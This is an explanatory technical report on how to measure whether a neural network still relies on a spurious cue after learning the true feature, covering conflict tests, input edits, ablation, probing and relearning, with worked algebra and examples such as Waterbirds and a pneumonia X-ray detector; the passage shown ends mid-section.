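# Measuring how much a neural network still relies on a spurious cue: conflict tests, input edits, attribution and ablation

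## What it means for a network to stop relying on a cue

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training runs the network on labelled examples, compares its outputs with the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nothing in this procedure indicates which property of an example makes its label correct. If nearly every photograph of a cow in the training data shows grass, a network that detects grass will score well without detecting cows. Grass is then a *spurious cue*, often called a "shortcut", which is a property of the input that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The *core feature* is the property that determines the label, here the animal.

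Networks often learn the cue first, because it is easier, and the core feature later. They may still rely on the cue after accuracy has risen. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) found that small networks keep the cue even after they have fully learned the core feature. *Residual reliance* is the influence the cue still has on the output at that stage, and *full replacement* is the claim that the network now relies on the core feature and the cue has no influence left. Researchers check that claim by testing the network on inputs where cue and label disagree, editing the cue, using attribution methods and probes, or switching off internal components. These measurements can give different answers for the same network, partly because "it no longer uses the cue" can mean at least five things.

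The problem is older than modern networks, and parts of it were called, for example, dataset bias and covariate shift. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped these cases and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched the label.

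### A pneumonia detector that read the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from Indiana University's patient network for testing. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. The images also contained clues to their source. For example, the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image often differed by site. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two training sources.

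The usual score in this field is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Sorting the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia network reached 0.931 on the same pool, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on the NIH's and 0.815 on Indiana's. Much of the 0.931 therefore probably came from telling the two hospitals apart. Here the spurious cue is the hospital of origin, and the core feature is how pneumonia looks in a lung.

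*Correlation strength* is how closely the cue and label go together in the training data. Zech and colleagues varied it by drawing sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia, changing only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images and 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are rough because that set held only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the stronger correlation clearly raised the pooled score and did not improve the Indiana score. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar pattern, with models losing half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

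Ordinary test data cannot reveal whether a network relies on a cue if they contain the same correlation as the training data. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) makes this point about Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of bird pictures in which the type of background correlates with the type of bird. A network that identifies birds by their background scores well on a test set with the same correlation.

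Qiu and colleagues define correlation strength exactly. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a function of the string that always equals the label, and the cue is another, simpler function of the string. The two agree on a fraction λ of the training examples and disagree on the rest. At λ = 0.5 the cue carries no information about the label, and at λ = 1 the training data give no way to tell the cue from the core feature.

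An example from the disagreeing group is a *conflict input*, in which the cue points to one label and the core feature to another. At λ = 0.9, a network that has learned only the cue classifies 90% of examples correctly, and training still has to correct its errors on the conflict inputs. The question of whether the core feature replaces the cue usually arises in this setting. The network tends to learn the cue first, stall in accuracy, and learn the core feature later, but in some of the tasks that Qiu and colleagues built, it learned both features at once.

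### The parts of a network that the tests refer to

A network consists of layers of *neurons*. Each neuron computes one number, its *activation*, from the numbers in the previous layer. A layer's activations define a point in *activation space*, which has one dimension per neuron. Information about a cue can be spread across several neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, describes neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and concepts that correspond to a direction in activation space involving many neurons.

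Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and some image classifiers, also contain *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the input to another, for example from an earlier word to a later one. Heads and blocks of neurons add their outputs to a shared running total, so one component can cancel what another added.

A network's final output is a raw score for each label, called the *logit*. In an image classifier, the last layer of neurons feeds the logits directly. *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) measures a neuron's importance for a label by multiplying its average activation by the weight that connects it to that label's logit. The *margin* is the right label's logit minus its rival's; if it is negative, the network is wrong. With two labels, a margin *m* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)) for the right one. Margins are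 useful because probabilities change little near certainty. Raising the margin from 4 to 6 moves the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%, so a real influence on the output can look small when measured in probability.

Three tools come up repeatedly. An *attribution method* scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output, often as a heat map over an image. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to see whether some piece of information can be read from them. *Ablation* means switching off or overwriting an internal component and recording how the output changes. Barez and colleagues do not count a probe's success as causal evidence because an ordinary probe only reads activations without changing the network, whereas ablation interferes with the computation.

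### Five claims

Below, *x*(*z*) is an input whose cue has the value *z*, and *x*(*z′*) is the same input with only the cue changed to *z′*.

**The first claim is that the network is right when cue and label disagree.** *Conflict accuracy* is the share of conflict inputs that the network labels by the core feature, and the *cue-choice rate* is the share it labels by the cue. The two add up to one when there are only two labels, but with more labels the network can also pick one that neither the core feature nor the cue supports.

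Conflict accuracy needs to be compared with accuracy on inputs where cue and label agree, because a network can fail on conflict inputs if it is bad at the task. Suppose a bird classifier ignores the background and is right on 80% of pictures, whether or not the background fits the bird. It gets 20% of the conflict inputs wrong, but changing the background would never change its output. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) make a related distinction in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They trained image classifiers on data with and without a planted cue and split the resulting rise in errors into a part from taking up the cue and a part from losing core features.

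**Claim 2 is that the output does not change when the cue changes.** The quantity is the average absolute difference between the margins on *x*(*z*) and *x*(*z′*). In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define the strict version, in which a predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to the cue if *f*(*x*(*z*)) = *f*(*x*(*z′*)) for practically every input and every pair of cue values. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review should not change the predicted sentiment at all.

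A network can fully satisfy the first claim and still fail this one. Suppose the bird itself contributes 5 to the margin, and the background adds 1 when it fits the bird and subtracts 1 when it does not. The margin is then 6 or 4, so the network is right on every conflict input, but swapping the background still changes the margin by 2. Qiu and colleagues use this same form, a core part plus a cue part, to analyse their networks. The remaining reliance on the background causes no errors until the core feature is faint. On a dim photograph where the bird contributes only 0.5, a misleading background brings the margin to −0.5 and the network gets the answer wrong, an error that a test set of clear photographs would not reveal.

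The definition depends on a *counterfactual edit*, a change to the cue that leaves everything else unchanged, but real edits can miss part of the cue. Painting over the metal token in the X-rays would not have hidden which hospital they came from. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, a network could identify the source with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 regions alone.

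Some tests instead use *suppression*, which weakens or removes one kind of information without adding a contrary cue. Singla and Feizi added noise to chosen regions of photographs. For the class "drake", a standard network's accuracy fell by more than 40% when the noise covered a spurious feature and by less than 5% when it covered a core feature. The difference between suppressing a cue and reversing it matters in the dispute over whether networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely on texture.

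If researchers can't edit the inputs, they can use a weaker check, which is to compare the network's outputs across groups of inputs that have the same label but different cues. Veitch and colleagues prove that, when the label is a cause of the input, an invariant predictor must show no difference between such groups. A network that shows no difference may still rely on the cue, because the cue could raise some outputs and lower others and leave the groups looking alike.

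**Claim 3: no internal component passes the cue on to the output.** The measure is the change in the margin when the network runs on *x*(*z*) but the activations of some set of components are overwritten with their values on *x*(*z′*). The claim holds if the change is zero for every set. One such set is the whole network, and overwriting it gives the output for *x*(*z′*), so claim 3 implies claim 2.

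The second claim does not imply the third, because contributions can cancel. Suppose one attention head adds 2 to the margin whenever the picture contains grass, and another subtracts 2. Removing the grass doesn't change the output, but overwriting either head alone shifts the margin by 2. The cue still affects both heads, and the output stays the same only while their contributions cancel, which they might not do on unfamiliar inputs.

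In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) took small transformers that could already do tasks such as counting a given symbol in a string, and trained them further on a new task (fine-tuning). The old ability seemed to disappear, but the networks had mostly learned a thin "wrapper" around the old computation, and removing a few weights or neurons was often enough to bring the old behaviour back. The study concerned an ability rather than a spurious cue, but a network could likewise stop showing a cue's influence in its outputs while keeping the mechanism that uses the cue.

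The words "every set" also matter because checking components one at a time can miss a cue that several of them carry. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided four kinds of image classifier into six blocks each and retrained blocks with and without the planted cue. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy, and the separate contributions generally did not add up to 100%. In ablation, other components also tend to make up for one that an experimenter has switched off, which is called *self-repair*.

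**The fourth claim is that the cue can no longer be read from the activations.** The natural way to measure this is to take a probe's accuracy at recovering the cue and subtract its accuracy from some baseline. *Conditional probing* (2021) formalizes this comparison. The choice of baseline makes a large difference. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), a network received 32 binary inputs, and one of its tasks was the easy one of reporting a single input. A probe could read that input from a late layer with at least 98% accuracy before the network had been trained at all.

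So this claim can be false even when the first three are true. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which a probe recovered, with high accuracy, properties that the network's task did not require. A cue's share of the variance in the activations does not measure how much the network uses it, either. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the network also learned a hard feature, the parity of four other inputs, and computed both features perfectly. Each feature fed one output, yet the easy one explained far more of the variance.

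Behaviour and readability can also change at very different speeds. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The deleted rules' share of the generated text soon fell from about a half to near zero. Internally, the networks kept treating deleted and retained rules as equivalent until they had received orders of magnitude more training. In the meantime, they still used the deleted rules to interpret the text they were continuing. A spurious cue might likewise remain readable because the network needs it for another part of the task.

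**Claim 5. The network does not relearn the cue unusually fast under further training.** Psychologists since Ebbinghaus have used "savings" to mean the head start a learner has when relearning forgotten material. For a network, let *T* be the number of training steps it needs to relearn the cue from data in which the cue predicts the label, and let *T*₀ be the number needed by a comparable network that never learned the cue. Savings are 1 − *T*/*T*₀, and the claim holds when they are zero.

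Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, measured savings, or faster relearning, in speech recognition networks that they trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates. Shuffled audio gave 25.4%, so the network had in effect lost the language. Networks with this kind of history still relearned their first language 14% faster than networks that had never been trained on it. Replacing their earliest layers with those of a network without that history removed a significant part of the advantage.

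The result also depends on the data used for further training. Work on *unlearning*, the deliberate removal of information from language models, uses relearning as a standard test of whether the information is really gone. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on texts in the same format about different people or things brought the forgotten answers back, while training on texts about the same people or things in a different format did not. An estimate of savings for a spurious cue should therefore be reported with a description of the retraining data.

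### Which measurement addresses which claim

Full replacement, taken literally, requires that the network has learned the core feature and that claim 2 holds for all the inputs it will meet. Claims 4 and 5 require more, because a network can store a cue without letting it affect the output. People use the same sentence for all five claims, and the measurement they chose is often the best clue to which one they mean.

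Most of these quantities are at or near zero when the claim is true, but also when the test is too weak to detect anything. These tests therefore need a *positive control*, which is a run of the same test on a network known to use the cue, to show that the test can detect reliance. Attribution methods and probes are usually grouped as one family, though they provide evidence about different claims. The fifth claim lies outside the four families because testing it requires training the network again.

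| Claim | Quantity to estimate | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Right when cue and label disagree | Conflict accuracy, compared with accuracy where they agree | Tests on conflict inputs |
| 2. Output does not move with the cue | Average size of the change in margin when only the cue changes | Edits of the cue; attribution methods, which estimate its share of the output |
| 3. No component passes the cue on | Change in margin after overwriting a set of components with activations from the edited input | Ablation |
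| 4. Cue not readable from activations | Probe accuracy above a baseline | Probes |
| 5. No unusually fast return | Savings in training steps against a network that never learned the cue | Further training on data where the cue predicts the label |

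## A small network that keeps the cue after learning the core feature

The artificial task of Qiu and colleagues gives the clearest demonstration that a network can learn the core feature and still keep the cue. Both features are known functions of the input, so the cue can be clearly distinguished from the core feature. The task is also simple enough that the influence the cue should have late in training can be calculated, and therefore what each kind of measurement would give for the same network.

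### The task and its two metrics

In each string of +1s and −1s, the core feature depends on one set of positions and the cue on a smaller, separate set, and the remaining positions are noise. In one version of the task, both features are *parities*, meaning each is the product of the entries at its positions, which is +1 when an even number of them are −1. Parities are hard to learn because knowing all but one of the entries doesn't help in guessing the product. In the main experiment, the core feature was a parity of ten positions, the cue was a parity of four, and the two agreed on 90% of the training examples (λ = 0.9).

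The other version uses *staircase* functions, which take the sign of the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on. A network can learn these one term at a time, so Qiu and colleagues consider them closer to real data. The core feature had 14 terms and the cue had 7.

The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons. It trained on a constant supply of new examples, so it could not reduce its errors by memorizing the conflict inputs.

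One of the two things Qiu and colleagues measured was the correlation between the network's chosen label and each feature, averaged over all possible strings, half of which are conflict inputs. If the network is right on a share *a* of the inputs where cue and label agree and on a share *b* of the conflict inputs, its correlation with the core feature is *a* + *b* − 1 and its correlation with the cue is *a* − *b*. A network that follows only the cue has a correlation of 0 with the core feature and 1 with the cue, while a network that always gets the label right has correlations of 1 and 0. Because the correlation with the cue is the difference between two accuracies, it is evidence only for or against the claim that the network is right when cue and label disagree.

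The other metric, the *decoded correlation*, comes from probing the hidden layer. Qiu and colleagues froze that layer, replaced the last layer with a new one trained on balanced data to predict either the cue or the core feature, and tested the result on further balanced data.

### What the network kept

In the parity task, the network's answers first matched the cue almost perfectly and only later matched the core feature. The network took longer to learn the core feature when the cue was simpler or the correlation was stronger. The training time hardly changed until λ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

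How much of the cue the network kept depended on λ. When λ was around 0.6, the decoded correlation with the cue fell as the network learned the core feature, and so did the total weight on the neurons that carried the cue. At high values such as 0.9, both stayed high even after much more training. Adding a penalty on large weights, a common way to remove what a network doesn't need, did not change this.

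The two features also ended up in different neurons. Some neurons put large weights on the cue's positions early in training, and almost all of them kept those weights. The neurons that eventually computed the core feature had not taken up the cue at the start. Qiu and colleagues saw the same division in a four-layer network, where core neurons in one layer took input mainly from core neurons in the layer below.

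Their evidence for a similar division in image classifiers is weaker. They retrained the last layer of each classifier once for the core feature and once for the cue, and counted the neurons that received a large weight each time. For Waterbirds, this gave 135 core neurons and 72 cue neurons, with only 6 in both groups. But two groups of those sizes, drawn at random from the 1,622 neurons that counted as active before retraining, would also share about 6. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the groups shared 12 neurons, and random groups would share about 14. The counts are compatible with separate neurons for the two features, but they do not show that training causes the separation.

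A network can only retain a cue that it has learned, and it usually learns a cue only if the cue is easier than the core feature. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on stacked pairs of pictures. The top picture (the cue) and the bottom picture (the core feature) both always matched the label. The researchers then blanked out the top picture. When the top picture had been a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom one was a coat or a dress, accuracy fell to 50.8%, which is chance level. With airplanes and cars on top, which are harder to tell apart than the clothes, accuracy was 99.0%. However, Qiu and colleagues found that a cue almost as complex as the core feature still slowed learning.

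### Why the cue stays

Training favours the cue at first because its signal is much stronger. For parities, Qiu and colleagues calculated how strongly the first training step pushes the weights towards each feature. Their result implies that the push towards a cue of *s* positions is larger than the push towards a core feature of *c* positions by a factor of roughly (2λ − 1)·n^((c−s)/2), where *n* is the string length. Once the network has learned the cue, it gets most examples right, and those examples contribute little to further learning. This reduces the push towards the core feature to 4λ(1 − λ) of its size without the correlation, which is 36% at λ = 0.9 and 4% at λ = 0.99.

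This explains the order of learning. To see why the cue remains afterwards, suppose that the network's output is the sum of a core part and a cue part:

output = γ_c f_c + γ_s f_s

Here f_c and f_s are the values of the core feature and the cue, each +1 or −1, and γ_c and γ_s are the strengths with which the network uses them. The label is f_c, and the network answers +1 when the output is positive. Its margin is therefore γ_c + γ_s when cue and label agree and γ_c − γ_s when they disagree. With the usual loss for classification, the average training loss is

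L = λ log(1 + e^−(γ_c + γ_s)) + (1 − λ) log(1 + e^−(γ_c − γ_s))

Now hold γ_c fixed and ask which γ_s gives the lowest loss. Setting the derivative with respect to γ_s to zero gives

λ / (1 + e^(γ_c + γ_s)) = (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(γ_c − γ_s))

The network gives the wrong label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(γ_c + γ_s)) when cue and label agree, and 1/(1 + e^(γ_c − γ_s)) on conflict inputs. At the optimum, the second probability is λ/(1 − λ) times the first. With λ = 0.9, conflict inputs are nine times rarer, so at the optimum the network gives the wrong label nine times as much probability on them, which it can only do by using the cue.

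Writing *u* for e^(γ_s) and *K* for e^(γ_c) turns the condition into a quadratic equation:

(1 − λ)K u² − (2λ − 1)u − λK = 0

Its positive solution is

u = [(2λ − 1) + √((2λ − 1)² + 4λ(1 − λ)K²)] / [2(1 − λ)K]

When the network has not learned the core feature, γ_c = 0 and K = 1. The square root is then 1, so u = λ/(1 − λ) and γ_s = log(λ/(1 − λ)). This is the log-odds that the cue is right, and Qiu and colleagues derive the same value for a network that sees only the cue. As γ_c grows, K becomes very large and the terms without K become negligible. Then u² approaches λ/(1 − λ), so γ_s approaches ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)), half its starting value.

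| Strength of the core part, γ_c | Best γ_s at λ = 0.6 | Best γ_s at λ = 0.9 | Best γ_s at λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.28 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.12 | 2.39 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.30 |

The algebra shows that γ_s never falls below half the log-odds, however long training continues. Qiu and colleagues instead write that γ_s goes to zero as γ_c goes to infinity, and that the cue persists in practice because training always stops at a finite γ_c. The lower bound makes a stronger case for persistence than their argument does. It also fits their conclusion that the cue's weights settle at significant values when λ is high, even in a network that is confident about the core feature.

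The cue's share of the output does go to zero, because γ_c keeps growing while γ_s levels off. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) proves how slowly this happens in linear classifiers whose core feature predicts the label perfectly. After training time *t*, the ratio of the cue part to the core part is at most of the order of log(λ/(1 − λ)) / log *t*. Halving this bound requires squaring the training time. In the paper's simplest simulation, the cue's share seemed to level off at a value that depended on the correlation, although in theory it was still falling toward zero.

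The table also explains part of the difference between λ = 0.9 and λ = 0.6. At λ = 0.6, the best γ_s is only about 0.2, so little keeps the network relying on the cue, although the algebra still predicts a small, nonzero influence.

### Later theory and experiments

The most direct follow-up to the 2024 results of Qiu and colleagues is a theoretical paper, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026). It studies a network with one hidden layer, trained on strings whose label depends on whether the first two entries differ. The cue is the third entry. The paper uses λ for the share of conflict inputs, so its λ = 0.1 corresponds to 0.9 in this report.

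They proved that the network learns the cue first and exponentially fast. If the share of conflict inputs shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as the length *d* of the strings grows, the network keeps relying on the cue. Its accuracy approaches 100% where cue and label agree and 0% on conflict inputs, even after as many examples as it would need to learn the core feature alone.

LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a partial analysis for a fixed share of conflict inputs, the case that matters for residual reliance. In the simulations, networks with ten neurons could learn the core feature if conflict inputs were common enough. The neurons split into separate groups for the cue and the core feature. The cue weights rose and then fell, but stayed above zero, so the network never fully lost the cue. The partial analysis follows a single idealized neuron, and there is still no proof for the whole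 network. Without the core feature, the cue part of the neuron settles at the log-odds, as in the first row of the table. The core part then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is more than four times slower at λ = 0.99 than at λ = 0.9.

Two other theoretical results support parts of the argument. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that relying on a cue can improve a model's predictions on new data from the same source, which is why doing so lowers the loss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network learns a frequent and strong cue faster than the core feature.

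Experiments since 2024 suggest that retention also depends on how the network is trained. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the staircase task with λ = 0.9, an eight-term core feature and a single-entry cue. It compared plain stochastic gradient descent, which Qiu and colleagues used for their Boolean tasks, with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. At a similar training loss, the decoded correlation with the cue was 0.78 with gradient descent and 0.36 with Adam. This is not a clean test of retention, because the network trained with gradient descent had not finished learning the core feature. Its decoded correlation with that feature was only 0.51. The network trained with Adam had learned most of the core feature, with a correlation of 0.87, and its cue was much less readable than the other network's.

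*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that larger learning rates reduced reliance on the cue across many datasets, including a parity task in which 10% of the training examples were conflict inputs. Qiu and colleagues used a small learning rate of 0.0001 for their Boolean tasks.

The algebra gives the best γ_s for a network that can adjust it freely, so these findings do not contradict it. They may arise because the cue lowers the training loss very little once the network has learned the core feature. At λ = 0.9, using the cue lowers the loss by about 0.007 when γ_c = 4 and by about 0.0001 when γ_c = 8. With reductions this small, details of the training method could determine whether the network keeps the cue. The 2024 result therefore shows that a network can keep a cue after learning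 the core feature, and that doing so lowers the training loss, but it does not show that every network will keep it.

### Every measurement on one network

If λ = 0.9 and a network has learned the core feature well, with γ_c = 4, the best γ_s is 1.123. The margin is then 5.123 where cue and label agree and 2.877 where they disagree. We also assume that separate neurons carry the core feature and the cue, as in the parity task, and that no other component has a redundant copy of the cue.

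| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy where cue and label agree | 100% |
| Conflict accuracy | 100% |
| Correlation of the chosen label with the cue, on balanced data | 0 |
| Probability of the right label | 0.994 where they agree, 0.947 on conflict inputs |
| Change in margin after flipping the cue | 2.25 |
| Cue's share of the margin where they agree | 22% |
| Change in margin after switching off the cue part | 1.12 |
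| Training loss before and after switching it off | 0.011 and 0.018 |
| Loss on balanced data before and after switching it off | 0.030 and 0.018 |
| Accuracy of a probe for the cue | 100% |

Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the core feature had fully replaced the cue, even though a probe would find the cue perfectly preserved. The accuracy and probe results are both correct, but neither measures how much the cue influences the output. Flipping the cue does, because it changes the cue part from +1.123 to −1.123 or the reverse.

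Switching off the cue neurons shifts the margin by half as much as flipping the cue, because it removes the cue's contribution instead of reversing it. Overwriting those neurons with their activations from the flipped input would shift the margin by the full 2.25. Two researchers could therefore report effects that differ by a factor of two for the same neurons if one switched them off and the other overwrote them.

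The direction of an ablation's effect depends on the test data. Switching off the cue part lowers the margin where cue and label agree and raises it on conflict inputs. The loss rises by two thirds on data like the training set, where cue and label agree nine times out of ten, and falls by about 40% on balanced data. Accuracy stays at 100% in both cases. The average change in margin on balanced data is exactly zero, so an experimenter who averages the changes without first taking absolute values would find no effect.

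Conflict accuracy can also rise suddenly during training. Suppose that γ_s stays at its best value while γ_c grows from zero. At first the cue part is larger, so the network gets every conflict input wrong. The two parts are equal when γ_c = ½ log((3λ − 1)/(1 − λ)), which is 1.42 at λ = 0.9. Beyond that point, the network gets every conflict input right. Conflict accuracy thus jumps from 0% to 100% when the cue still supplies half of the margin on inputs where it agrees with the label. After that, conflict accuracy stays at 100% even if the cue's influence declines further.

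### Inputs in which the core feature is faint

The calculation so far assumes that the core part is equally strong for every input. This can be true of parities but not of photographs, as in the earlier example of the dim picture of a bird. Suppose γ_s stays at 1.123, but the core part contributes only 0.5 instead of 4 on some test inputs.

If the cue agrees with the label on a faint input, the margin is 1.62 and the network gives the right label a probability of 0.84. If the cue disagrees, the margin is −0.62, the probability is 0.35, and the network gets the answer wrong. Without the cue part, the probability would be 0.62 in both cases and the network would always be right. On faint inputs, the cue therefore makes the network more confident when it agrees with the label and causes errors when it disagrees, but never corrects a wrong answer.

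These errors occur only on conflict inputs where γ_c is below γ_s. If one conflict input in ten is this faint, conflict accuracy is 90%, while accuracy on inputs where cue and label agree stays at 100%. On an ordinary test set with λ = 0.9, the network would be right 99% of the time. Conflict accuracy therefore depends on how many test inputs fall below the threshold of 1.12, whereas flipping the cue measures the threshold itself.

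Faint inputs in the training data also make the cue more useful. Suppose a tenth of the training examples have a core part of 0.5 and the rest have 4, independently of whether the cue agrees. Minimizing the average loss over both kinds gives a γ_s of about 1.49 instead of 1.12. The network then relies more on the cue for all inputs, including clear ones, and the threshold for errors rises.

### Why retraining the last layer helps

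The algebra also suggests balancing the data as a remedy. If cue and label agree on half of the examples, then λ = 0.5, the log-odds are zero, and the best γ_s is exactly zero for any γ_c. When separate neurons carry the two features, it is enough to freeze the hidden layer and fit a new last layer on balanced data, which can reduce the cue neurons' influence on the output and leave the core neurons in use.

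Qiu and colleagues checked this by measuring last-layer weights. In the parity task, the average weight was 1.53 for core neurons and 0.97 for cue neurons before retraining. After retraining on balanced data, the averages were 0.57 and 0.01, so the ratio rose from 1.6 to 57. In the staircase task, the ratio rose from 1.8 to 17. Retraining the last layer on the original data, with λ still at 0.9, reduced the average cue-neuron weight in the parity task only to 0.16. Some weight on the cue should remain in this case, because the best γ_s is still positive on such data. LaBonte and Muthukumar also found separate groups of neurons in their simulations, and they give this as one reason why this kind of retraining works.

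The method can only use what the hidden layer has learned. Qiu and colleagues built a harder image task in which the core feature was cat or dog and the cue was truck or car, with λ = 0.95. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised the correlation with the core feature from 0.375 to 0.55, compared with 0.70 for a network trained on balanced data from the start.

If the retraining brings γ_s to zero in the network from the table, neither flipping the cue nor switching off the cue neurons changes the output any longer. A probe still recovers the cue perfectly because the hidden layer has not changed. Further training on data in which the cue predicts the label would only have to restore a few last-layer weights to make the network rely on the cue again.

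## Testing on inputs where the cue and the label disagree

In a conflict test, researchers give a network inputs in which the cue points to the wrong label and record its answers. They don't need access to the network's weights or activations, so outsiders can run the test. To build one, researchers combine every value of the cue with every label, keep the conflict inputs out of training, match them to the other inputs in difficulty and length, and choose what to measure. A mistake at any of these steps can make a network look more or less reliant on the cue than it is.

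### Building the test

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by pasting two types of bird onto two types of background, which gives a grid of four cells. Cue and label agree in two cells and conflict in the other two (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water). With *K* labels and one matching cue value for each, there are *K* agreeing cells and *K*² − *K* conflict cells.

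Some cues don't fit such a grid. In MultiNLI, a network must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The cue is a negation word such as "never", which often appears in contradictions. The absence of a negation word doesn't point to any one label, so the cue-choice rate has a clear meaning only for sentences that contain one.

The test needs inputs from every conflict cell. If the training data include waterbirds on land but no landbirds on water, a network could learn to predict "waterbird" whenever the bird is a waterbird or the background is water. That rule is correct in all three training cells but wrong for every landbird on water.

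The conflict inputs must also be new to the network. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on 4,795 Waterbirds pictures, only 56 of which showed waterbirds on land. It classified every training picture correctly, including the rare ones. On new pictures, it was right 97.3% of the time overall but only 60.0% in its worst group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also describes classifiers that often fitted the rare groups perfectly in training but did poorly on new examples of them.

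Test results also depend on which inputs are in the conflict cell. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, used CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, the cue is gender, and blond men are rare. They included only blond men without glasses in the training set and only blond men with glasses in the test set. One training method's worst-group accuracy was 56.3% on this split and 91.0% on the original data, although the lower figure varied widely between runs. They also corrected a known error in Waterbirds, where three species of landbird are labeled "waterbird". The correction raised another method's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%, so some of the apparent reliance on the background came from wrong labels.

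Conflict inputs should be as hard as agreeing ones apart from the cue. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw both from the same pool of objects and add the cue afterwards. If that isn't possible, researchers can check whether discouraging use of the cue helps. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared an ordinary network with one trained to give rare groups more weight, which penalizes using the cue. They measured the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods that the second and first networks gave the correct labels in the worst test group, so a positive value means the second network did better. It was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different surroundings. Low worst-group accuracy on NICO++ therefore probably has other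 causes. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. MultiNLI is less clear, because Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on it from 66.0% to 77.7% by training for the worst group.

For text, length is an obvious difference to remove. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) studies reward models, which score answers for use in training other models. In one of its datasets, the unrelated sentences averaged 6.6 words and the sentences paired with them averaged 14.7. The paper estimates how the models' preference depends on the difference in length and reports the preference at equal length. It also replaces each unrelated sentence with one of matching length from elsewhere in the dataset. Replacement is safer because it doesn't assume a particular relation between length and preference.

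The cue can be the length of an answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects a set of 1,000 pairs of answers, all of them conflict pairs. In each, people preferred the shorter answer although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that ignored length could still do badly on this set if people's preferences in such pairs are hard to predict, so its score should be compared with its score on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

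### Choosing what to measure

Conflict accuracy doesn't distinguish errors that follow the cue from other errors. The cue-choice rate counts answers that match the cue by accident, and it misses cases in which the cue leads the network to an answer that matches neither the cue nor the label. Reporting only the ratio of the two measures also hides how large they are. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, which discusses images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, that rates of 8% and 2% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%.

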